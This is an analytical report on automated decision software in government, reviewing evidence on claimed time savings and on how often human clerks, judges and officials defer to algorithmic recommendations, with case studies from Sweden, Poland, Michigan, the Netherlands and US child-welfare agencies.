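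Other changes may also have lowered the cost per decision. The share of parents who applied online rose from 89% to 99%, which meant fewer paper forms. Parents also changed how they applied, which contributed to the rise in the number of decisions. If they split the same leave into more applications, each decision may have covered less leave, and the cost per decision would have fallen without any gain in efficiency.

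Most of the 23% reduction since 2013 also seems to have come in the first year, when software decided just 28% of applications. If 269 kronor is the cost per decision for 2014, the total that year was about 700 million kronor, and it fell only another 7%, to 650 million, by 2019. The new system may have saved clerks time on the other 72% of applications as well, or the agency may have cut costs in some other way that year. Automation plausibly explains the saving, but the records aren't enough to work out how much each added percentage point of automation saved.

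Some of the potential saving was lost. According to Riksrevisionen, some clerks found it hard to trust the system and repeated checks it had already done. The agency told the auditors that it had achieved the expected benefits after about a year and a half, but it couldn't produce documents to support this.

It is less clear that elapsed time improved. The agency has no average from before 2014, and the average rose from 6.7 days in 2015 to 8.3 days in 2019, partly because of new guidance on income. In 2019 automatic decisions averaged 3.1 days, so cases that involved a clerk must have averaged about 15 days.

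### Falling costs without more automation

In the audit's other two services, a reader could easily credit automation with savings it didn't produce. The cost of handling individuals' tax returns halved between 2012 and 2019, from 1.3 billion kronor to 650 million. But the tax agency had probably been automating returns since the 1980s, and the share that software handled alone rose only slightly, from 86.9% in 2015 to 89.7% in 2019. Riksrevisionen attributes the fall in cost to a shift of staff towards company returns and to changes in internal accounting.

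Although nearly 90% of tax returns were fully automated, between 900 and 1,100 full-time staff still worked on returns. The agency spent the equivalent of 340 full-time jobs on problems such as wrong totals and on comments that taxpayers had written on the form. It estimated that paper returns contained five times as many of these problems as digital ones, so improving the form may save more clerk time than improving the decision software.

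The number of learner's permit cases rose by 32% between 2011 and 2019 while the staff stayed at about 70, so each clerk covered about a third more cases. A rising automation share can't explain this gain, because the share was already above 50% when the agency began measuring it in 2012 and stayed fairly constant. Applicants saw little of the gain, as a permit took 21 days on average in 2019. The average is that long because it includes the time the agency spends waiting for documents such as an eyesight certificate. The software decides complete, simple applications the same day.

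Of the 13 agencies in the auditors' survey, ten said that automation had saved money and nine that it had let them reduce staff. All 13 said that clerks could spend more time on complex cases. These are the agencies' own assessments, and when the auditors examined three of the agencies more closely, they found that the records often couldn't confirm such claims.

### What the Swedish savings leave unchecked

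A time saving is worth less if the agency doesn't know whether the faster decisions are correct. In 2016 the social insurance agency checked 1,000 random parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. It had planned more checks since 2014, but by October 2020 it still hadn't made random or risk-based checks permanent. That summer it also removed automated decisions from its regular internal control, to focus that control on clerks' work, and the targeted checks meant to replace it hadn't started. The transport agency stopped sampling fully automated permit decisions in 2018, saying it had never found an error that way.

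Software made about 1.85 million parental benefit decisions in 2019, so a 1% quality sample would have been about 18,500 cases. At an assumed 15 minutes each, and using Indiana's figure for a year's working time, checking them would have taken fewer than four full-time clerks. The lack of these checks therefore doesn't explain the fall in staff, but it meant the agency couldn't tell how many of its automated decisions were wrong.

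The automation share for parental benefit has since risen to about 74%. Without a matching count of clerks, that figure doesn't show how many more hours the agency has saved.

| Study | Step timed or counted | Reported saving | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado unemployment claims (Magesh and colleagues) | Drafting follow-up questions, timed by software | 4 seconds, not distinguishable from zero | Good for this step and this small model, but only eight clerks |
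| UK interview summaries (Home Office) | Reviewing a transcript, logged by clerks | 23 minutes (32%) | Weak: no random assignment described, small comparison group, specialists' checks apparently left out |
| UK policy search (Home Office) | Finding country policy, logged by clerks | 37 minutes | Weak, though the two groups had similar cases |
| Canadian visitor visas | Eligibility assessment of simple files | 87% faster | Very weak: the department doesn't explain the measurement |
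| Swedish parental benefit (Riksrevisionen) | Staff and costs for the whole service | 19% fewer clerks, 27% lower cost per decision | Fair evidence of a saving, weak on its size |
| Swedish tax returns (Riksrevisionen) | Costs for the whole service | Costs halved | No evidence that automation caused it |
| Swedish learner's permits (Riksrevisionen) | Staff and costs for the whole service | 31% lower cost per decision | No evidence that a higher automation share caused it |

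## How often reviewers follow the machine

Clerks who sign whatever the software recommends will look fast, so a time saving is hard to interpret without knowing how much they defer. An agency can easily count how often clerks accept a recommendation, but that count is a poor measure of deference.

### Why high agreement doesn't prove deference

Suppose a clerk who grants or refuses applications is right 90% of the time on her own, and the software is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. With only two possible decisions, they also agree when both are wrong, so the clerk would match the software in 86% of cases without seeing its recommendations.

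In practice the clerk and the software will get some of the same cases wrong, because they work from the same file. If an employer reports the wrong dismissal date, both will probably get the case wrong. At one extreme, the clerk makes all of the software's mistakes plus another five per 100 cases, and the two agree 95% of the time. At the other, they never get the same case wrong, and they agree 85% of the time. Any rate between 85% and 95% is therefore possible even if the clerk ignores every recommendation.

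If the reviewer agreed with the software 99% of the time, its recommendations must have changed some of her decisions. But she would be right at least 94% of the time, compared with 90% on her own. High agreement with accurate software can be a good sign overall and still hide deference in the few cases where the software is wrong.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much judges can agree with software without deferring to it. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to require cash. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculated the software's recommendation for every hearing but showed it to the judge at only some of them, chosen at random.

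| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash when the software recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required no cash when the software recommended none | 85% | 89% |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. Someone who knew only the 75.5% figure might have thought the software had far more influence than it did. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, and the software alone would have done worse than the judge.

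### A better measure of deference

To measure harmful deference, an office can look only at cases where the software is wrong and compare two error rates:

deference = wrong decisions after wrong advice (%) − wrong decisions on the same kind of cases without advice (%)

The subtraction removes the mistakes that clerks would have made anyway. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 cases.

| | Cases | Clerks wrong without advice | Clerks wrong with advice |
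| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software is right | 950 | 80 | 30 |
| Software is wrong | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 100 | 65 |

When the software is wrong, clerks who see its advice are wrong 70% of the time and clerks who don't are wrong 40% of the time. Deference is the difference, 30 percentage points. If the office didn't subtract the 40%, it would blame the software for 20 mistakes that it didn't cause. Advice reduces total mistakes from 100 to 65, even though it adds 15 in cases where the software is wrong. The office can't see either effect from the agreement rate, which rises from 89% to 95.5% with advice.

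The measure is an average, so clerks who reject recommendations out of distrust can offset colleagues who defer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes counting only the cases where the person and the software would give different answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to estimate this from a comparison group that gets no advice. In the table, 60% of unaided decisions differ from the wrong advice, and receiving the advice lowers that share to 30%. Clerks therefore accept wrong advice in half of the cases where they would have disagreed with it.

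In a laboratory, researchers can ask participants to decide first, then show them the machine's advice and let them change their answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this two-stage design as standard in recent studies, but warns that neither the agreement rate nor the share of changed answers shows whether people were right to follow the advice. The design may understate deference in real offices, where clerks often see the recommendation before forming their own view.

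Offices also need a lot of cases to measure deference, because accurate software is seldom wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 40% to 50%, an office needs about 385 wrong recommendations in each group. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, it needs about 7,700 cases with advice and 7,700 without, and somebody has to establish the right decision in each. This is one reason most available figures are agreement or reversal rates.

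### Poland: overrides in just under 1 in 100 cases

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the software used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and answers from an interview. About two-thirds of people got the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help. Around 30% got the third, and job centres had little to offer them in practice.

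A clerk could accept the profile or change it. In early statistics, clerks changed just under 1 in 100 profiles, and later research put the share at under 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. They had to justify their decision only when they departed from the software's result.

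The clerks' acceptance of the results doesn't mean that they trusted the software. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the software so rarely overrode it. It reports that their reluctance depended on policy and on how each office worked, and that clerks also worked around the software without openly correcting it.

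One way clerks influenced the software's result was through the interview answers. They had to fit what people said into fixed options, such as 22 possible obstacles to returning to work, and some chose answers with the resulting profile in mind. If the software then produced the profile the clerk wanted, she had no need to override it. Suppose a clerk does this in 8 of 100 interviews and overrides the result in one other. The records would show 99% agreement, although in nine cases she rejected the profile the software gave or would have given.

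The override rate does not separate clerks who deferred to the computer from those who agreed with it or had already influenced its result. The proportions probably differed between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's result was final in many areas, while in others it was only part of a broader assessment.

Deference would have been hard to measure here even in a trial, because a clerk could think a profile unhelpful but nobody could check it against a correct one. The labour ministry had tuned the scoring to put a planned share of people in each group (at first 60% in the second) and hadn't estimated anyone's chances of finding work.

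### Michigan: what the reversals show about staff involvement

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to identify fraud and set penalties. The software made some fraud findings alone, and staff had some involvement in others. The state eventually checked the findings.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share wrong or reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made by software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
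| Made with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All cases in the final count | more than 62,000 | about 70% |

The 93% comes from a state review covered in Michigan Public's *State review*, and the 47.5% from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement didn't necessarily halve the error rate, because the agency didn't divide the cases at random, and staff may have worked on those where the evidence was stronger or the claimant had replied. If 47.5% of the software's fraud flags in those cases were wrong, staff who approved every flag would have produced the same error rate.

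The reversal rate could also mean that staff caught most of the software's errors, because the review covered only accusations that became fraud findings. If staff received 100 accusations as unreliable as those the software made alone, 93 would be false. If they confirmed the seven true ones and six of the false ones, they would have stopped 87 false accusations, but about 46% of their findings would still be wrong, which is close to the actual rate. The reversal rate is therefore consistent with staff catching none of the software's errors or more than 90% of them.

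The reasons for the reversals suggest that many of the mistakes weren't due to deference. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. If Anna earned $2,600 in four weeks and then lost her job, averaging would make it look as though she earned $200 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those when she claimed benefit. A clerk who applied this method without any software would have reached the same wrong finding. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

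A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many employers were slow to do. Another 22.5% of reversals relied on information that the agency obtained or considered only after the original decision. A clerk couldn't have found it in the file, but a phone call might have produced some of it. In 5% of reversals, or about 340 cases, the claimant hadn't been overpaid, so there could be no fraud. A careful check might have caught those at the time.

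The figures still show that staff involvement was a poor safeguard. Staff took part in the process for at least 6,872 people or cases whose fraud findings the agency later withdrew. The agency's phrase, "some level of staff involvement", could mean a full investigation or a brief approval.

In the final count, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings and said it would refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) also lists $20 million in 2024 for a lawsuit over the system, *Bauserman v. Michigan UIA*. The people whose findings were reversed in that count hadn't appealed, so an error rate based on successful appeals would have missed all 44,000 findings.

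### Three Dutch experiments with conflicting evidence

In an experiment, researchers can set the advice in advance and make other evidence contradict it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked Dutch participants to imagine they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a 1-to-10 score predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which evidence to believe.

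Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The table shows how many participants followed the scores and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
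| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among citizens, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). None of the experiments showed the greater trust in algorithms that the researchers had predicted.

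This doesn't rule out deference. No group decided without a score, so the experiments can't show how many participants would have dismissed the same teacher without one. People might also defer equally to algorithms and consultants. Contradictory evidence is also easier to notice in a three-row table than on page 40 of an asylum interview.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname for half of the participants and a typical Dutch one for the rest. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

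Citizens dismissed this teacher 12.3% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. The evidence for this gap is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.042 for a test in the predicted direction and 0.083 for a two-sided test. The gap was mostly in the group with human advice, where the rate was 12.9% for the Moroccan name and 6.2% for the Dutch one. In the group with the algorithm, the rates were 11.6% and 10.6%, though the difference between the two groups' gaps could be chance.

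Civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the low-scoring teacher more often when she had the Dutch name (8.3%) than when she had the Moroccan one (5.0%). The survey took place weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms.

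Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants warier of both algorithms and discrimination. The 498 civil servants who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms followed the two kinds of advice at similar rates (6.9% and 8.8%), which gives this explanation some support. But nobody ran the experiment on civil servants before the scandal. The civil servants surveyed may also have given the answers they thought proper, especially since a government-owned research programme ran the survey.

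Selective adherence can also occur in real decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises research finding that Kentucky judges overrode a recommended bail default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. An override rate averaged over all defendants would not show this difference.

### Child-welfare clerks who saw wrong scores

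A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment on how clerks respond to wrong advice. Clerks on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. The software labelled some of the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and a clerk needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those. The fault caused some of the data used to calculate the scores to appear as zero.

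De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the clerks had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software arrived. Clerks responded to the software. They investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose recalculated scores qualified for the "mandatory" label.

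Clerks didn't follow the label automatically. They investigated 66% of the reports that the software showed as mandatory, and 57% of those where the label was wrong. Except in the top range, they showed more sign of noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. These choices seem sensible, because more than half of the underestimated cases received services after investigation, compared with 15% of the others.

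The 57% doesn't measure deference, because the reports with a wrong label were probably less serious than those with a correct one. The label added 17 percentage points if clerks would have investigated 40% of them without the software, but nothing if they would have investigated 57% anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't estimate this baseline because they couldn't apply the fault to reports from before August 2016. The recalculated score is also only a better prediction, and many of the wrong scores were close to it. The study is good evidence that clerks noticed some errors, but not of how often wrong scores misled them.

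De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. Whether reviewers follow a mistaken recommendation may therefore depend as much on the direction of the error as on its size.

### Newer trials with working officials

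A more recent trial, described in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), randomised whether child-protection teams in a Colorado county could see a similar score. It followed 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. About 170 staff took part, in teams of around five, whereas the bail trial evaluated a single judge. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

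The score changed which families the teams investigated, but they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score. The improvement on a combined index of possible harm was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so its size is uncertain. An agency that judged the software by how often teams agreed with it might have concluded that it had no effect.

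Lee and colleagues varied the advice itself, although they studied admissions officers at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to 73% of 19,545 applicants, and showed officers one of the two scores at random. If officers deferred to the score, applicants should have done better when the officer saw the higher one.

Among applicants with two different scores, the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected, which is a little too strong. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error includes an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. Also, 45% of the score differences were only one step on a ten-step scale. The trial rules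 out heavy deference to the score, but a small effect remains possible.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

Laboratory studies find automation bias more often than studies of professionals doing their usual work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave online workers unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The four studies that found no automation bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 18% of the time, compared with 8% for cadets at the US military academy.

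Field and laboratory studies also involve different errors. An experimenter can make the advice plainly wrong, while many of the faulty scores in Allegheny were only slightly wrong. Small errors give clerks fewer chances to show deference. Clerks there could listen to the allegation and look up the correct records, whereas a laboratory participant who sees only the software's inputs is less likely to catch its mistakes.

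The kind of advice matters too. The child-welfare and admissions software mostly gave scores, which officials had to combine with other information. In Poland, the software put each person in a group and the clerk had to justify any change. The bail software also recommended a decision, yet the judge, when shown the recommendation, went against it about a quarter of the time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, similarly finds modest effects in laboratory studies and frequent overrides in several field studies.

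The field trials may still understate deference in government offices generally. Allegheny County disclosed its software fault, and the Colorado county agreed to a randomised trial and trained its staff not to rely on the score alone. Agencies that do such things probably also take more care over how clerks use software. The Polish and Michigan figures come from ordinary operation, where deference may well be more common, but neither agency collected the comparison data needed to measure it. The UK visa grant rates by colour also lack such data.

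## What makes reviewers defer

Polish clerks almost never changed the computer's result, while the Wisconsin judge went against the software's recommendation at about a quarter of the hearings where he or she saw it. Experiments that change one working condition at a time can help explain such differences, although most tested people who weren't government clerks.

### The effort of disagreeing

A clerk can often accept a recommendation with one click, but to reject it she may have to work out the right answer or write a justification. So if she is only half convinced that the software is wrong, she may accept the recommendation.

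Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on 2,784 online workers in the US. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some wrong on purpose. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Some workers, chosen at random, only had to mark a figure as incorrect. The rest also had to type in the right one.

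Workers who had to type the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures and let more wrong ones through, though Beck and colleagues call this a weak tendency. These workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

The extra work therefore discouraged mistaken objections as well as justified ones. Suppose clerks receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. They override 30 of the wrong ones and 40 of the correct ones, so 60 cases end in a mistake. A new rule then requires a written reason for each override, and clerks make a fifth fewer overrides of each kind. They now override 24 wrong recommendations and 32 correct ones, which leaves 58 mistakes. The office makes two fewer mistakes overall, but six more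 people get a wrong decision because a clerk accepted the software's recommendation.

The effect may be larger in an office than in the experiment, because writing to a manager takes more work than typing a number. It may also be smaller, because clerks are trained and know that a real person's claim depends on the answer. The experiment doesn't measure deference itself, because it had no group that read the tables without the AI's figures.

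Beck and colleagues propose having one group check automated suggestions and another correct the wrong ones. A benefits office could let a clerk flag a recommendation and pass the file to a second clerk without writing anything. The second clerk would have to read the file again, and the first would need credit for the flagged case. Junior UK visa clerks didn't get credit for the applications they re-routed.

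### IPIC: an explanation only for rejections

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Officials accept or reject each recommendation. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year requesting documents about the tool, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

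Privacy International argues that both rules push officials towards accepting. The explanation rule plausibly does, since it makes rejecting slower. If accepting takes three minutes and rejecting takes seven, an official who rejects 10 of 100 recommendations needs 340 minutes, while a colleague who rejects 30 needs 420. The time limits could work either way. They might lead a hesitant official to reject, because she would have longer to change her mind, but they also give an official who accepts too quickly less time to undo it.

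The Home Office described the tool differently in a freedom of information case before the UK's information regulator, the ICO. It said that a member of staff considers the recommendations, that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects", and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action isn't appropriate. Even if all of this is true, the explanation rule can still discourage rejections, because an official with a long list of cases saves time by accepting.

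In *Home Office* (November 2024), the ICO let the department withhold parts of the rules that IPIC uses. The decision dealt with disclosure and didn't assess the quality of the human review. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, of 18 August 2025, asks the ICO to examine IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses for electronic monitoring. The group says that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. The ICO doesn't seem to have published a ruling on the complaint.

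The Home Office could test the effect of its rule by waiving the explanation requirement for a random half of cases and comparing rejection rates. It could also require an explanation for both answers, but that might add paperwork without much more thought, as with the pasted notes in Croydon's visa files.

### Time pressure and targets

A clerk in a hurry has less time to look for evidence against a recommendation, and accepting it gives her an immediate answer. Some people may instead ignore the recommendation, because reading and weighing it also takes time.

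*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them doctors with over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

On average, participants' final estimates were about halfway between their own first estimate and the AI's. This matters most near a cut-off. For example, one method of DNA analysis requires at least 25% tumour cells. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then moved halfway towards an AI estimate of 40% would end up at 30% and approve a sample that was in fact below the limit.

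Participants made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 (7%), the participant's own estimate had been on the right side of the 25% line, but they moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the AI's estimate moved them from the wrong side to the right one. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good on this yes-or-no question, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average.

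Correct judgments became wrong 19 times in 280 both with the countdown and without it. A trial of this size would probably have missed an effect smaller than a doubling, so the result is weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. Participants did move further towards the AI's estimate under the countdown, covering 54% of the distance on average compared with 48% without it, and this difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017).

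Rosbach and colleagues also report that these errors were larger under the countdown, about 28 percentage points from the true value compared with 19 without it. They conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But each group had only 19 errors, and their sizes varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

People rarely give the same estimate twice, and no participant repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. The 7% is similar to the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from an earlier review of several medical fields.

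Earlier studies disagree about the effect of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. A third study found that time limits made it harder for people to move away from an AI's prediction of students' performance. A study of shoppers' price judgments found no effect of time pressure on how much a first figure influenced them.

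Unlike a pathologist with a ten-second limit, a clerk with a target of 45 decisions a day can spend 20 minutes on one file if she hurries through the next few. She chooses which cases get less attention, and these are likely to be the ones where a recommendation makes the answer look obvious. None of these experiments tested a daily target.

### Expertise and training

Experts should be harder to mislead, because they can check a recommendation against what they know. *What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from three features. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

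The rates given earlier for following wrong AI advice, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* also gives lower, unadjusted figures of 3.9% and 9.0%. These appear to count switches to a wrong answer as a share of all tasks with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

The paper suggests that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Following advice is sensible for someone who is guessing. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove this difference, because each person had only five practice rounds. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025,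 after AI tools had become far more familiar.

The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they failed to switch to a correct AI recommendation about as often (in 44.4% of the tasks with AI advice, compared with 45.1% for the public). Some of those who didn't switch may have distrusted the AI, and others may have been confident in their first answer.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* also links expertise at a familiar task to less automation bias. Among the studies that found the bias, the evidence was much weaker in the three that gave experts a realistic task. In two others, participants with medical knowledge did unfamiliar work, such as labelling articles by topic. The survey suggests that people put in less effort when they have no stake in the result. If so, lack of motivation would matter as much as lack of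 knowledge, and a comparison across studies can't separate the two.

Among the pathologists, each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, then 10–15, then over 15) was associated with a 6-point smaller shift towards the AI's estimate on a 100-point scale. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Experts can still be swayed by wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26%.

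Expertise can also fade if people stop using it. A report on AI risks for governments by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. If clerks lose skill in the same way, an office whose reviewers catch most mistakes at first could gradually lose that ability. High turnover, like that among UK asylum decision-makers, would speed up the loss.

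People also depend more on AI when they have more information to weigh and when the evidence conflicts, according to the survey of explainable AI studies. Routing rules send these cases to clerks, so an office that automates its simple cases may leave its clerks with the cases where they are most likely to defer to the AI.

### Advice that confirms a first impression

A clerk who already leans towards refusal may accept a recommendation to refuse without looking further, but question a recommendation to grant. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found this pattern in an experiment with a mock predictive-policing system, where Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment.

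A clerk who follows advice only when she already agrees with it isn't deferring, but she limits the benefit of the software. Suppose she is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the software makes the same mistake in five of them. Its recommendations confirm her error in those five and could correct her in the other five, but she rejects the corrections and still makes all ten mistakes. She may also feel surer about them. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when they had the AI's estimate, and they moved closer to the AI on the images where they felt more confident.

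Stereotypes could steer this process too, although the Dutch experiments on teachers' scores gave conflicting evidence of it.

Deference also varied with reviewers' general views of AI. About 1,200 of the workers in the greenhouse gas experiment had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those with more negative views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues describe these attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance.

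The experiment doesn't show that an agency needs sceptical clerks, because it rewarded distrust far more than ordinary casework would. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%, against 43% for one who accepted everything. In an office where 5% of recommendations are wrong, rejecting everything would score 5% and accepting everything would score 95%. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may have made them more careful.

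### When nearly every recommendation is right

A reviewer who finds no mistakes for weeks has little reason to expect one in the next file. A clerk who makes 45 decisions a day sees about two errors a day if her software is wrong in 5% of cases, but only about one a month if it is wrong in one case in 1,000. An extra minute of checking on every case adds up to 20 minutes for each error present at the 5% rate. At the lower rate it adds up to almost 17 hours, and even a conscientious clerk might decide to spend that time elsewhere.

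*What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The quotation doesn't include the size of the effect, and the comparison isn't between good and excellent software.

In the greenhouse gas experiment, the first three AI figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. Three cases may be too few to create a habit, and everyone then saw four errors in seven tables, so nobody experienced a long run of correct suggestions. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues report research in which early experiences with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that seeing an algorithm make a mistake can turn people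 against it, even if it is more accurate than people overall.

Better software can therefore make review less effective, but it seldom makes the final decisions worse. The invented figures below show how many errors get past a clerk as the software improves and the clerk pays less attention.

| Software errors per 1,000 cases | Share the clerk misses | Errors that reach applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
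| 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 40 | 60% | 24 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |

The danger is greatest when software improves just enough for people to stop checking it. When the number of errors falls from 50 to 40, more of them get through, because the clerk's attention falls faster than the number of errors. If it falls to 10, fewer get through than the original 20, even if the clerk misses them all.

Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less attentive, because the remaining errors are harder to see. Workers in the greenhouse gas experiment caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand what counts as a valid figure. Suppose old software makes 40 typing errors and 10 rule errors per 1,000 cases, and new software makes 5 typing errors and the same 10 rule errors. At the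 detection rates from the experiment, reviewers would catch 72% of the old software's errors but only 48% of the new software's.

An office could keep its clerks alert by planting known errors among the recommendations and telling clerks afterwards which errors they missed. Bengio and colleagues mention such "reliance drills" as a proposal. The office would need to stop planted errors from reaching real applicants, and if it planted too many, clerks might start to reject correct recommendations.

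### Who answers for the decision

If a manager asks about overrides but never about acceptances, agreeing with the software protects the clerk. Suppose an override that turns out to be wrong costs her four units of trouble, while signing a wrong recommendation costs only one, in the form of a bad conscience. If *q* is the chance that the software is wrong in this case, overriding costs her 4 × (1 − *q*) on average and accepting costs her *q*. She should override only if

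*q* > 4 × (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* has to be above 80%. A clerk who is 70% sure that the software is wrong would sign anyway. If she answered equally for both kinds of mistake, she would override at anything above 50%.

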